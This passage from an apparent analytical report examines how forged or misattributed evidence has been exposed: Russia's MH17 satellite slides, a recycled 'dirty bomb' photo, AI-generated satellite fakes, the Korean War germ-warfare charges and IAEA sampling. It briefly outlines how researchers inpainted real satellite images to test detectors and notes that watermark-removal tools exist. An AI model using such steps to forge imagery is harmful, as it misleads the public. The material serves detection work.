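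All this depends on the comparison images having the right dates. Bellingcat's *Who to Trust, Google or the Russian MoD?* (2015) explains how anyone could check the dates by entering the base's coordinates in DigitalGlobe's catalogue, sorting the results by date and comparing the free previews with Google Earth. For 17 July, a contributor to the Metabunk forum thread *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine* also found that the clouds in DigitalGlobe's preview matched those in a NASA satellite picture taken within five minutes of it. Bellingcat's *New Google Earth Satellite Update Confirms Presence of Buk in Eastern Ukraine* (2016) reported that Google Earth had added the 11:08 image to its public archive in June 2016, so checking no longer required buying it.

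Bellingcat ruled out accidental mislabelling because the ministry, after earlier accusations, had insisted that the images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time". I think that goes slightly too far, since an institution can stubbornly defend an error. But five of the six pictures have wrong dates, and all the wrong dates support the ministry's accusation against Ukraine. The ministry did not respond to a request for comment on Bellingcat's first report, according to Bodner (2015) in the *Moscow Times*.

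### Metadata and the software that looks for edits

Bellingcat also claimed that somebody had altered the pictures, and on this its evidence was much weaker.

The metadata of Pictures 4 and 5 showed that they had been processed in Adobe Photoshop. Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told *Der Spiegel* that this proved nothing, because the Russians needed some program to prepare slides for a briefing. His remarks are quoted here from Sputnik (2015), a Russian state outlet with an interest in them, but the point is correct, since the labels and enlarged boxes on the slides had to be added with some program.

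Bellingcat also used error-level analysis, which saves a JPEG image again and maps how much each area changes. This can expose a pasted patch. In Picture 4, the clouds stood out, and Bellingcat suspected that someone had added them to hide ground that would reveal the date. In Picture 5, the square areas around the vehicles stood out.

Kriese called the method subjective and compared Bellingcat's use of it to "reading tea leaves", according to an anonymous repost of the interview on ballingcat-moses (2015). Sputnik also reported that Neal Krawetz, whose website Bellingcat had used for the analysis, distanced himself from Bellingcat's conclusions. Sharp edges, blank white cloud or a change of contrast can make areas of an image differ even when nothing has been faked.

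In 2016 four researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California ran a new check on two slides using Tungstène, a professional forensic program that runs many filters over an image (Dill, Lewis and colleagues, 2016). In Picture 4 they judged the left-hand cloud "almost certainly digitally altered or added" and the right-hand one probably altered. In Picture 5 the photographic noise in the launchers looked more like the noise in the added labels than the noise in the surrounding field. In the enlarged boxes the launchers seemed unaltered, but parts of the ground around them matched each other suspiciously well. The researchers concluded that the slides had no credibility as evidence.

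Dill, Hanham and colleagues wrote that the alteration to the launchers could have been anything from trying to sharpen them to adding them outright. Their short announcement, *Russia Manipulated MH17 Photo* (2016), was less careful and put the accusation in its title.

Roger Cozien, who designed Tungstène, had warned against that step. *MH-17* (Parry, 2016), an article that accuses Western media of anti-Russian propaganda, quotes an interview he gave to *Time*. Cozien said that the filters detect anomalies, some of which result from how someone saved the file or how the camera works, and that the operator has to decide which ones result from manipulation.

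There are two reasons to take the warning seriously in this case. First, the ministry had said that it blurred the field in Picture 5 to hide how sharp its satellite's images were. If it blurred the ground but not the vehicles, the two would differ in sharpness, noise and compression even if nobody had pasted the vehicles in. Second, Bellingcat and Middlebury disagreed about the clouds. Bellingcat thought the oddity in the left-hand cloud was probably overexposure and found the right-hand one suspicious, while Middlebury was surer about the left. The two teams may have used different copies of the slide, but a method that clearly detects pasting should not depend on which copy is used.

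Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) reported that Middlebury had run the same program on photographs of a Buk in separatist territory and of what seemed to be smoke from the launch, and found no sign of alteration. This is mildly reassuring, but a better control would have been a genuine satellite picture blurred, labelled and shrunk in the same way as the ministry's.

### What survives without the software

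The finding that Pictures 3 and 4 were misdated still stands. It rests on a leaking vehicle, worn grass and plants, which anyone can compare by eye, and no critic of error-level analysis has challenged it. Parry, for example, criticizes the software and the analysts' motives in his article but does not mention the vegetation. He argues that Russia had no reason to fake anything, because Dutch military intelligence had reported powerful Ukrainian anti-aircraft systems in the east of the country. But the ministry needed to show that a launcher was in a particular field on a particular morning, and the presence of such systems somewhere in the east does not establish that.

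The evidence on Picture 5 matters more because this picture contains the accusation, but it is weaker. Bellingcat had no image of the Zaroshchenske field from 17 July. It relied on soil patterns, mainly dark patches that Google Earth shows had already turned light by 16 July. If the ministry's dates were right, the patches would have had to darken again by the 17th. This argument is persuasive, but in a small, blurred picture it is easier to misjudge the shade of a field than the absence of a pool of oil.

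Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker who writes the blog SatTrackCam (2016), used public orbital data to work out where the Russian satellite Resurs-P1 was at the stated time. According to a passage quoted by a reader beneath the Middlebury post, the satellite could have seen the field only at a slant, from somewhere between the north-west and the south-west. But the picture shows the launchers from almost directly above, so either somebody pasted them in or the picture was taken on another day or by another satellite.

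The MH17 images are therefore best treated as genuine pictures with false dates, and it is reasonable to suspect that they were also edited. The launcher stands in the same place at the base in every dated commercial image from 30 May to 27 July, but it is missing from Picture 4, which dates from early June. It may have left for a day, or somebody may have erased it, and the grass in the images can't show which.

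### The request for the originals

Middlebury asked Russia to give the unaltered files to the international team investigating the crash. A full-resolution original would show whether the launchers were part of the scene, and its technical data would give the satellite's position. Russia had a plausible reason not to publish such a file, which would reveal what the satellite can see, but could have shown it to investigators in confidence.

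Russia had already passed at least one of the slides, in some form, to the Dutch Safety Board. At the trial in 2020, according to Promote Ukraine, prosecutors said Russia had submitted satellite images of the Zaroshchenske area from 17 July to support its account. Those images may not have been the originals, and the published accounts cited here do not show that Russia ever met the request.

### What the prosecutors and judges concluded

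In June 2020 the Dutch prosecutor Thijs Berger told the court that Russian documents supporting the theory that a Ukrainian Buk missile shot down the plane had been manipulated, and that Russia "did not act in good faith", The New Daily (2020) reported. Russia's foreign ministry called this a lie. Its spokeswoman said the investigators had never accepted an invitation to inspect the missile logbooks, according to *Moscow Not Party to MH17 Crash Proceedings, Russian Foreign Ministry Says*. This dispute was about the missile's paper records, so it doesn't settle any questions about the satellite pictures.

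On 17 November 2022 The Hague District Court (2022) sentenced three men to life imprisonment for bringing down the aircraft and murdering those aboard, and acquitted a fourth. The court found that the missile had come from a farm field, which rules out the ministry's account of Zaroshchenske. NL Times' *Court* (2022) lists evidence including photographs of a smoke trail, satellite data with apparent traces of fire in the field, phone-mast records and an anonymous witness. The judges thought it "inconceivable" that anyone had fabricated so much. Because they could locate the launch from this evidence, they did not need to decide who had edited a slide.

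On 9 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17. According to the court's *Q&A* (2025), a registry summary that does not bind the judges, Russia had also "disclosed inaccurate and fabricated information" and obstructed the inquiry. The summary does not identify the items, so it should not be quoted as a ruling on the satellite images. The court took the facts about MH17 from the international investigation and the Hague judgment, so its finding does not independently confirm theirs. Russia had stopped taking part in the case in 2022, and the Kremlin called the ruling "null and void", The Moscow Times (2025) reported.

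### A recycled photograph: the "dirty bomb" charge

In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called several NATO counterparts on 23 October, and his ministry presented slides the next day. One slide included a photograph of bags of radioactive waste.

Slovenia's government said the photograph belonged to its radioactive waste agency, dated from 2010, and had appeared in the agency's presentations.

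None of the MH17 methods would have helped much with this picture, which had no landscape to compare and did not need editing. Catching a recycled photograph requires finding an earlier copy, either through a reverse image search or because the owner comes forward. This fails for a wholly generated image, which has no earlier copy, and for a photograph that was never public, so a state can avoid detection by using unpublished photographs from its own archive.

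As with the Niger papers, the charge itself still needed checking, and Ukraine invited the IAEA to look. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had already said that a month earlier inspectors had visited one of the two sites Russia named and found nothing undeclared. Inspectors then visited three sites, in Kyiv, Zhovti Vody and Dnipro, and on 3 November Grossi reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. This was much better evidence than the argument over the slide, but IAEA safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium, while a dirty bomb could use caesium or cobalt from a hospital or factory. The inspectors could check the charge at the sites Russia had named, but no inspection could show that nobody in Ukraine had such a source.

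## Checking images that may be AI-generated

On 28 February 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language daily, repeated the claim on X and posted two satellite pictures that supposedly showed the radar before and after the strike. Both pictures showed a base in another country, and an AI model had generated the damage.

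### How investigators exposed the radar picture

DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of the American naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The vehicles were in the same positions in both images, which established the place and date of the original.

The "after" picture had errors that anyone could see. According to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a row of parked cars stood in the same places as in the original, although the two pictures were supposedly taken more than a year apart, before and after a drone strike. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP, Summers (2026) noted buildings at the top and bottom that were missing from the "before" picture. Google's tool also found an invisible watermark showing that Google AI had made "all or part" of the image.

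Mismatches with dated images exposed the MH17 pictures. Here the giveaway was cars that matched when they should have moved.

The last check used satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus. DW notes that these images, published by the *New York Times*, showed real damage at the Bahrain base, but its details differed from the damage in the fake. The picture was therefore false even though Iran had hit the base it showed. The comparison did not establish what had happened in Qatar. On 3 March, Thompson (2026) found in *Fact Check* that neither officials nor updated satellite images had confirmed the loss of the radar. She was examining a different fake of the same radar, which showed a single eight-sided antenna, whereas Google Maps shows that the real radar has three round ones.

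The Tehran Times post drew more than 950,000 views, by DW's count. AFP's figure is "millions", probably because it includes copies in other languages. In the first two weeks of the war, the *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about it, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. That count includes every kind of picture, from burning ships to invented street scenes, but only the fakes that the newspaper caught.

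### When the real pictures arrive late

The best way to check a picture of fresh damage is to compare it with another source's picture of the same place, which became difficult in March 2026. Planet Labs, which runs the world's largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of all of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases from four days to two weeks. Vantor, whose predecessor's image exposed Russia's MH17 slides, blocked pictures of American and allied bases. Both companies said that they were not acting on government orders. According to DW, the purpose was to keep the images from being used for military targeting.

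Other operators filled only part of the gap. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, summarising *The Economist*, reported that Airbus published images of American bases in the Gulf as late as 9 March and that Chinese firms such as Jilin-1 and Siwei were selling more imagery. Sam Lair of the Middlebury Institute said the problem was "cadence and revisit rate rather than quality", meaning that the remaining satellites did not pass over often enough.

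A two-week delay matters less in a compliance dispute than in a news story. In 2015, the year after the crash, Bellingcat bought the image that exposed the MH17 slides, and it was as useful then as it would have been the next day. The check is impossible, however, if access to comparison images is blocked or if no other satellite photographed the site that day.

### How a model makes or alters an overhead picture

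Most current image generators are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description, so the finished image can show a place that does not exist.

A forger will usually prefer to alter a real image, because the roads, coastline and shadows are then already right. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, describe how they did this at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, to produce test material for detectors:

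1. Choose a genuine satellite image and mark the area to change.
2. Cut out a larger square around that area, so that the marked part fills 15% to 30% of it. The model does poorly outside that range.
3. Choose a reference picture of the thing to insert, such as an aeroplane, and match its size in metres to the size of the marked area.
4. Let the model fill the marked area, copying the reference and blending it with the surroundings.
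5. Paste the filled area back into the full image.

Every pixel outside the marked area is still genuine, so an examiner who compares the rest of the scene with archived images will find a match. The team had to choose sensible locations by hand, so it made only ten such images.

On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users zoom to any place and generate a picture of it from a typed description. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Earth AI Images Let Users Fake Events on Real Satellite Maps*, the model worked from real imagery of the exact spot, so an invented building had the right light and angle. Matt Korda, who writes about nuclear forces, used it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and published the result in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google withdrew the tool the next day, saying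 that people had shared images that seemed to break its policies, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Anyone can still make similar images by giving a screenshot of Google Earth to an image model.

### How well detectors do on satellite images

Research on detecting such fakes goes back at least to 2021, when Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues assembled 4,032 fake satellite images and as many genuine ones from Google Earth. They made the fakes with a CycleGAN, an older kind of image generator that redraws a picture in the style of others. Detectors soon learned to recognise its output. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two detectors on a mixture of this set and a larger one. They classified 95% and 87% of the test images correctly, but the test fakes came from the same two old generators as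 the training fakes.

In *GDD*, a later study from Oak Ridge, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on the Washington images. All five scored at least 98% on other images from that set, but between 45% and 64% on a new set made mostly with modern generators, where guessing would score 50%.

They then trained the same five on the new set and tested them under three conditions, each with equal numbers of genuine and fake images. The last column gives the false positives (genuine images wrongly called fake) in the hardest test.

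| Detector | Familiar generators | New generators | New generators and new sources of genuine images | Genuine images wrongly flagged in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% |

The third condition is closest to a real dispute, because an analyst seldom knows which model a forger used and may be looking at pictures from an unfamiliar satellite. The best detector in that condition, DINOv3-sup, caught 72% of the fakes. If 20 of 1,000 pictures were fake, as in the earlier document example, it would flag about 14 fakes and 66 genuine pictures, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

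DINOv3-sup also did worse than its average on pictures from RSPaint, catching only 101 of 333. The Oak Ridge researchers used RSPaint to alter real images, which is probably the kind of forgery that matters most. Genuine pictures with cloud, low contrast or bare ground were among the hardest for the detectors, and Co-SPY wrongly flagged 272 of 333 genuine images from one collection. Detectors may do as badly on images of weapons test sites, which are often in deserts.

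A related kind of software marks which part of an image someone changed. One such program, trained on an older set of altered satellite images, scored 0.95 out of 1 on that set and 0.27 on the new one. Arndt and colleagues raised the second score to 0.80 by training the program on their own alterations, but they did not test it on kinds of alteration it was not trained on.

Compression makes all of this harder, as it does with documents. How much harder varies across tests on ordinary pictures. *FAIR* (2026) proposes an addition to existing detectors that improved one of them, PatchCraft, by 18.55% on lightly compressed images but made it worse on heavily compressed ones. The method in *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) held up better, and its accuracy on images from one older generator fell only from 97% to 92% under severe compression. Neither result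 covers satellite images, and a picture that has been posted on X, screenshotted and sent through a messaging app has usually lost resolution as well.

AI-generated images are also likely to get harder to detect, because some developers treat being hard to detect as a measure of success. *TerraDiT* (2026) presents a generator of satellite images and counts it as an improvement when a simple detector identifies fewer of them as generated.

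### Watermarks

SynthID, the watermark in the radar picture, is a pattern that Google's image models hide in the pixels. People can't see it, but Google's software can find it. Finding it in that picture was much stronger evidence of AI generation than a detector's estimate.

A finding that Google AI was used on "all or part" of an image does not show which part, and somebody might have used it only to sharpen a genuine image. A guilty state could even run an authentic picture through Google's editor to add the mark, and then call the picture fake.

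If the software finds no watermark, the image may still be AI-generated. The forger may have used another company's model, or one that runs on their own computer and adds no watermark. IBTimes UK reports that tools for removing SynthID watermarks already exist. An intelligence service is less likely than a newspaper's social media editor to leave the watermark in place.

The physicist Alex Glaser made a more basic objection in 2023, that watermarking synthetic images does little about misinformation. His *Deepfake Geospatial Information* slides include synthetic satellite pictures of a German nuclear power plant, made for research. He called watermarking such pictures "easy" but suggested marking authentic images where possible. A later section covers signing images as a sensor records them. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes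 and deepfakes* (2026) that most phones still don't sign their pictures and most platforms don't show viewers the signing information.

### A procedure for an analyst

The order matters because the first four steps depend little or not at all on how convincing the picture looks, while the fifth becomes less reliable as image generators improve.

1. Find the raw file and the satellite pass. Ask for the original file, the satellite's name, and the time and angle of the shot. Public orbital data will show whether that satellite could have seen the place then, as Marco Langbroek did for one of the MH17 slides, and a commercial operator's catalogue should list the image. A forger can look up a real pass and quote it, so a match proves little, while a mismatch is close to fatal. The raw file is harder to invent than a slide. Many satellites record infrared and other bands as well as visible colours,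 but the Oak Ridge researchers had to use three-colour images because the pretrained models accept nothing else. A company's name on the picture is no substitute for the file. During the war an account on X with the stolen logo of MizarVision, a Chinese imagery firm, posted invented oil fires in Qatar, according to DW.

2. Look for the picture underneath. Compare the scene with dated archive images, and look for cars, ships or shadows that match too exactly. This exposed the Bahrain fake and will go on working for as long as forgers start from public images. A state that alters an unpublished picture from its own satellite will escape it.

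3. Order a second image from another operator. Choose one that neither side controls, and buy the image directly so that the accuser never handles the file. After a militant attack on the airport at Niamey in Niger, Vantor used its own imagery to help show that pictures of a burning terminal were fake, AFP reported. Better generators do not weaken this check, because a forger would have to corrupt the other company's archive too. It works best on things that last. A wrecked building will still be there after a two-week delay, but a missile launcher may not. Two companies that resell images from the same satellite count as one source, like the CIA's three reports on the Niger deal.

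4. Check radar or thermal data. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud, and a collapsed dome or a new building changes the echo. Thermal sensors can pick up a large fire. A forger who has only painted smoke on a photograph has not changed either record. But many of these sensors produce coarse images, so finding no trace of a single truck or a small fire means little.

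5. Only then run a detector. Use the least compressed copy available, and first try the software on genuine images from the same satellite and the same kind of terrain to see how many it wrongly flags. A high score is a reason to go back to the earlier steps. DW quotes a detector that gave a fake picture of burning Qatari oil fields only a 73% probability of being AI-generated, although the logo of Google's Gemini was visible in the corner.

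The third step fails if only the accuser's satellite photographed the object. A launcher that stood in a field for an hour may appear in one government's pictures and nobody else's. A later commercial image can show whether the field matches the one in the accuser's picture and whether vehicles left tracks, but it can't show whether the launcher was there.

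## When only the accuser holds the evidence: the germ-warfare charges of 1951 to 1953

During the Korean War, North Korea, China and the Soviet Union accused the United States of spreading disease from the air, and only investigators of their own choosing saw the evidence on the spot. When an accuser controls the ground where it says it found fleas, nobody else can go back for a second sample, whereas a satellite image of a field can be checked by photographing the field with another satellite.

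### The charges

North Korea made the first charge on 8 May 1951, telling the Security Council that American forces had spread smallpox the previous winter. The campaign faded that summer. On 22 February 1952 North Korea's foreign minister announced that American aircraft had dropped insects carrying plague, cholera and other diseases, and China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, backed him two days later. On 8 March Zhou said that 448 American aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects on north-east China within six days. According to Leitenberg's *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War*, China later claimed 955 sorties over the region in about a month, and attacks on 804 occasions in 70 Korean cities and counties.

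The accusers also had exhibits, which they listed as 18 species of insects, spiders and ticks, along with voles, clams, paper and cloth packets, pottery, and metal containers of the kind aircraft used to drop leaflets. About 25 captured American airmen signed confessions describing the bombs, the insects and the diseases. All of them recanted after returning home.

Part of the background was true. Japan had waged germ warfare in China during the Second World War, and the United States had then given immunity to Shiro Ishii, who ran the best-known Japanese unit, and his colleagues in exchange for their research. The Soviet Union had tried 12 captured members of the unit in 1949, so it knew how the Japanese weapons worked. The methods the accusers attributed to the Americans in 1952 closely matched Japan's.

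### Two commissions that took the samples on trust

Two international commissions endorsed the charges. The Moscow-aligned International Association of Democratic Lawyers toured North Korea and China in March 1952 and reported 22 incidents. The World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation, then convened a scientific commission, whose 669-page report alleged 50 more. The scientific commission's chairman, Joseph Needham, was an eminent British biochemist and a Marxist who had helped investigate Japan's germ attacks during the Second World War.

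Neither commission did any fieldwork. A Chinese government commission had collected the samples and testimony and supplied the report's long background material on insects and epidemics. At a press conference, somebody asked Needham what proof he had that the plague bacteria he was shown came from an unusual swarm of voles, as the Chinese said. "None," he replied. "We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." The commission's Swedish member said that the delegates had "implicitly believed" the accusers' evidence. Needham was probably sincere, which made the report more persuasive, but his sincerity was not evidence of where the bacteria came from. Inspectorates now try to avoid this problem by collecting and sealing samples themselves, as the next section describes.

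Only one of the ten members was a bacteriologist, the Soviet academician Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) identifies him as a general in the Soviet security service. He had been the chief medical expert at the 1949 trial. Mao followed his suggestion and asked Stalin on 24 June 1952 for four more Soviet specialists to help prepare the commission's report. The accusers therefore supplied the exhibits, the commission's only bacteriologist and some of the help with drafting.

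### The offers of an impartial inquiry

US Secretary of State Dean Acheson called for a Red Cross investigation 11 days after the North Korean announcement. The table, based on Leitenberg's account, lists the main proposals that followed.

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March to April 1952 | The International Committee of the Red Cross would send three Swiss, two Indians and a Pakistani | The Soviet delegate at the UN rejected it, China and North Korea never replied directly, and the Red Cross gave up on 30 April |
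| March to April 1952 | The World Health Organization (WHO) would help to control epidemics | China and North Korea refused after a month's silence |
| July 1952 | The Security Council would ask the Red Cross to investigate | Ten votes in favour and a Soviet veto |
| July 1952 | The Council would conclude from the refusals that the charges were false | Nine in favour, one abstention and a Soviet veto |
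| 23 April 1953 | Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, Sweden and Uruguay would investigate for the General Assembly | The Assembly approved it by 51 votes to 5 with 4 abstentions, but China and North Korea would not cooperate |

China said that the Red Cross and the WHO were not free of political influence, and that their visit would only help the Americans measure how well the germs had worked. These objections had some basis, since the UN was fighting against China in the war and Communist China had no seat there. But India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, privately suggested an impartial investigation, and China did not answer him either.

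The historian Weathersby, in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, found Soviet foreign ministry files showing that Moscow helped plan the refusals. In March 1952, before North Korea had asked for advice, the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had his staff look for legal grounds to turn down the Red Cross. In April the ministry sent Stalin a draft reply that North Korea could use to decline the WHO's offer.

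### What scientists could say from outside

Outsiders could still judge whether the story made sense. It was winter, and insects dropped on snow would freeze. Plague had been endemic in Manchuria for centuries, and smallpox and typhus were already spreading through Korea. After studying the published photographs, the American bacteriologist René Dubos, who had worked on his country's biological weapons programme, said that the Chinese had misidentified some of the bacteria and that insects could not carry any of those shown. Three Canadian scientists attributed the reports of strange insects to the enormous search, since people told to look for unusual insects will find some.

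The accusers also never claimed to have shot down an aircraft carrying germ weapons, though they counted hundreds of sorties. According to American records, the only biological agent the United States produced for weapons during the war was a wheat disease. Those records come from the accused, so they deserve less weight than the absence of any claim to have shot down such an aircraft.

In 2002 American and Chinese scientists analysed about 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections, including some that China had attributed to American attacks. All were local strains. An attacker could have used a local strain to avoid blame, but that is hard to reconcile with the allegation that the American air force left its containers on the ground.

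Leitenberg faults the United States for relying on denials and requests for an inquiry when it could have assembled an independent panel to compile prewar disease records and sample insects in South Korea. The 669 pages received no serious scientific reply. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, told him in 1952 that the evidence was "nonsense from a scientific point of view" but did not suggest that Britain publish an explanation.

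### The Soviet documents of 1998

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published extracts from 12 Soviet documents. One was a fragment of a cable from Mao to Stalin, and the others dated from April to June 1953, soon after Stalin's death. In several, Soviet officials who had served in North Korea told Lavrentiy Beria, one of Stalin's would-be successors, how they had helped prepare evidence.

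A former security adviser, Glukhov, says that the advisers created two false areas of infection, for which the North Koreans wanted cholera bacteria from corpses in China, and that they set off explosions near the visiting scientists to frighten them into leaving. The Soviet ambassador, Vladimir Razuvaev, describes false plague regions, staged burials and a proposal to infect prisoners awaiting execution to obtain bacteria from their bodies. A draft message to Mao dated 2 May 1953 states that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious" and recommends dropping the subject.

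These papers have a poor provenance. Somebody copied them by hand in the Russian Presidential Archive, which did not allow photocopying, and then typed them up. The typed copies therefore have no stamps, signatures or file numbers, and nobody knows how the copyist chose which papers to copy. Scholars have not had access to the originals. Weathersby judged the papers genuine because their names, dates and events agree with many other sources, and because their contents are so complex and interwoven that a forger would have struggled to invent them.

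She also raised the possibility that the documents were authentic but their contents false. Beria was building a case against a rival, the former security minister, and Soviet investigators routinely extracted untrue statements for such purposes. She argued in reply that the whole leadership acted on the statements, halting a worldwide campaign and offending Mao. Glukhov says the scientists visited North Korea and fled explosions, while Razuvaev says they never came to the affected areas and the charges did not go off, so at least one of them was wrong. A forger would probably have made the two accounts agree, so the contradiction slightly favours authenticity.

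Later releases from Russian archives support parts of the set:

- In 2010 an archive published the full text of Mao's cable of 21 February 1952, along with Stalin's reply and other messages. This confirms the fragment. But Stalin's reply speaks of American germ warfare as a fact, so it does not show that the charge was invented.
- In 2016 two records of the Soviet leadership's agenda emerged. They show that it discussed the germ-warfare allegations on 24 April 1953, as the copied papers indicate, but they do not reproduce the testimony.

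In *Soviet, Chinese, and North Korean False Allegations of Biological Weapons Use*, Leitenberg says that the Russian releases ended any question about the papers' authenticity. That is too strong, since the most damaging statements are still publicly available only as copies of copies. He also reports that three former Soviet officials privately confirmed the papers, but dates this to 1990, eight years before the papers surfaced. The date is presumably a mistake, and a wrong date is not always a sign of forgery.

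The best additional evidence is a short memoir by Wu Zhili, who headed the health service of China's forces in Korea. It is dated 1997, and a Chinese journal published it in 2013, after his death. Wu called the germ war a "false alarm". He wrote that his laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on the first insects, and that the party leadership cabled that there had been no attack but the scare could help with hygiene work. When the commissions needed plague bacteria, he wrote, an assistant spent five days fetching two tubes from Shenyang. Razuvaev said in his statement that North Korea's health minister obtained bacteria in Mukden, an older name for Shenyang. The Soviet papers were published in 1998, so Wu could not have taken the Shenyang detail from them if he really wrote in 1997, but someone who forged the memoir later could have.

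### The case for believing the charges

China and North Korea have never withdrawn the accusation, and some Western writers still defend it. One is Thomas Powell, whose father, an American editor in Shanghai, was prosecuted for sedition by the United States after he published the charges. Powell argues in *Biological Warfare in the Korean War* that a hoax would have needed thousands of participants and decades of secrecy. The Soviet papers, however, describe only a few prepared sites, and frightened soldiers searching for insects could have produced many of the other reports in good faith. The secret also leaked early, in 1957, when the Hungarian journalist Tibor Meray wrote that people at a Hungarian hospital in North Korea had blamed Chinese soldiers for planting the packets.

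Powell also finds the airmen's confessions too detailed to be invented, because they include dates and the names of briefing officers. But a captured airman could give real names and dates whether or not he had dropped germ weapons, so these details do not confirm the charge. Powell has a point about the retractions, though, because servicemen who might face a court martial had good reason to take their statements back. The airmen were under pressure both when they confessed and when they retracted, so neither set of statements should count for much.

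His father spent years requesting American files and never found a document that proved the charge. Powell says this is because officials scrubbed the record. Some files do seem to be missing, but if missing files count as evidence of guilt, nothing in an archive could ever clear the accused. The CIA reasoned the same way about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

Powell's strongest objection is to the provenance of the Soviet papers, which he calls forgeries in Truthout's *Suppressing US War Crimes*. He also calls Wu's memoir a forgery, because an autobiography by Wu describes the same events differently and in another style. The Chinese military historian Qu Aiguo raised similar objections to the Soviet copies in 2008, but concluded only that "we cannot deny" American use, a weaker claim than the official one.

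The charges were almost certainly false, and this conclusion would hold even without the 1998 papers. The samples were untraceable, the biology was implausible, no weapon was captured, and the accusers refused every outside inquiry.

### How much a refusal should count

An impartial inspection would help an honest accuser and could expose a fabricator, so refusing access should lower the weight given to a charge and to every sample offered in support of it. The second American draft of July 1952 went too far in proposing to reduce that weight to zero, because a country at war has other reasons to keep foreigners out. A useful test is whether the accuser suggests any inspectors it does not control, which the accusers of 1952 never did. Access counts only if the inspectors choose where to go, since a fabricator may willingly show them a prepared site.

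Russia's 2022 charges about Ukrainian laboratories seem to pass this test, because Russia demanded an investigation. Russia first used Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for consultation. The only earlier formal meeting under that article was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops. In September 2022, Russia presented four main items: an American patent, the collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories, a drone that it said could spray aerosol, and the Pentagon's funding. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, sorted the positions of the 89 parties and one signatory that attended. Only Russia alleged a violation, 42 states rejected the charge, and eight supported the process or said questions remained.

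Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, with a 310-page dossier that repeated what it had presented at the meeting. Its draft resolution would have set up the first Council investigation under the convention, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). The resolution needed nine votes in favour, but on 2 November two members voted for it, three voted against and ten abstained.

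The proposed commission would have consisted of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States, and would have had 28 days to report. The draft did not specify who would lead the commission or how it would gather evidence. Norway objected that the state making the complaint had also written the terms of the inquiry. Russia risked little by demanding an investigation like this, so the demand should add little to the credibility of the charge.

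The United States voted against an investigation of itself, which should also count against it, but less than the refusals of 1952. Russia was not the only party with access to the evidence on the patent and the funding, and the Americans and Ukrainians had answered the allegations in Geneva. Unlike in the "dirty bomb" dispute, there was no trusted inspectorate to turn away, and a UN official told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity for such an inquiry.

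Lentzos concludes that 13 Council members considered the allegations unsupported. The statements in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) are more mixed. Ireland, Albania and Norway said that Russia had no credible case, but India and the United Arab Emirates gave procedural reasons for abstaining. Ghana said that a formal investigation requires "a compelling prima facie case", meaning enough evidence to justify looking further. That condition protects states from inspections that a rival demands without good reason, but a state with a true charge could not meet it if all its evidence were secret.

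## Keeping custody of physical samples in IAEA and OPCW inspections

The Korean War commissions relied on an accuser's word. To avoid this, the IAEA and the OPCW have their own inspectors collect samples and keep a chain of custody, a documented record of who held each sample, when and under what seal, from collection until a laboratory analyses it. Each precaution guards against a particular fraud or mistake, so anyone reviewing a disputed result can ask which precautions the inspectors had to skip and what could have gone wrong.

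### An IAEA swipe, from the wall to the result

Plants that process uranium or plutonium shed tiny particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all. Since the 1990s, IAEA inspectors have wiped dust from walls and equipment with cotton cloths 10 centimetres square. *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, an article by Wagman in the IAEA's magazine, reports that laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on one cloth. But such a sensitive method can also detect dust that inspectors carried in from a plant they visited earlier.

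1. **The kit.** Inspectors bring clean cloths with them, so nobody at the site supplies any. Before they start, they swipe their own clothing. If a surprising particle turns up on that cloth as well as on the one from the wall, the inspector probably brought it.
2. **The pair.** One inspector handles the used cloths and the other handles the equipment, which keeps dust from one room off the cloth meant for the next.
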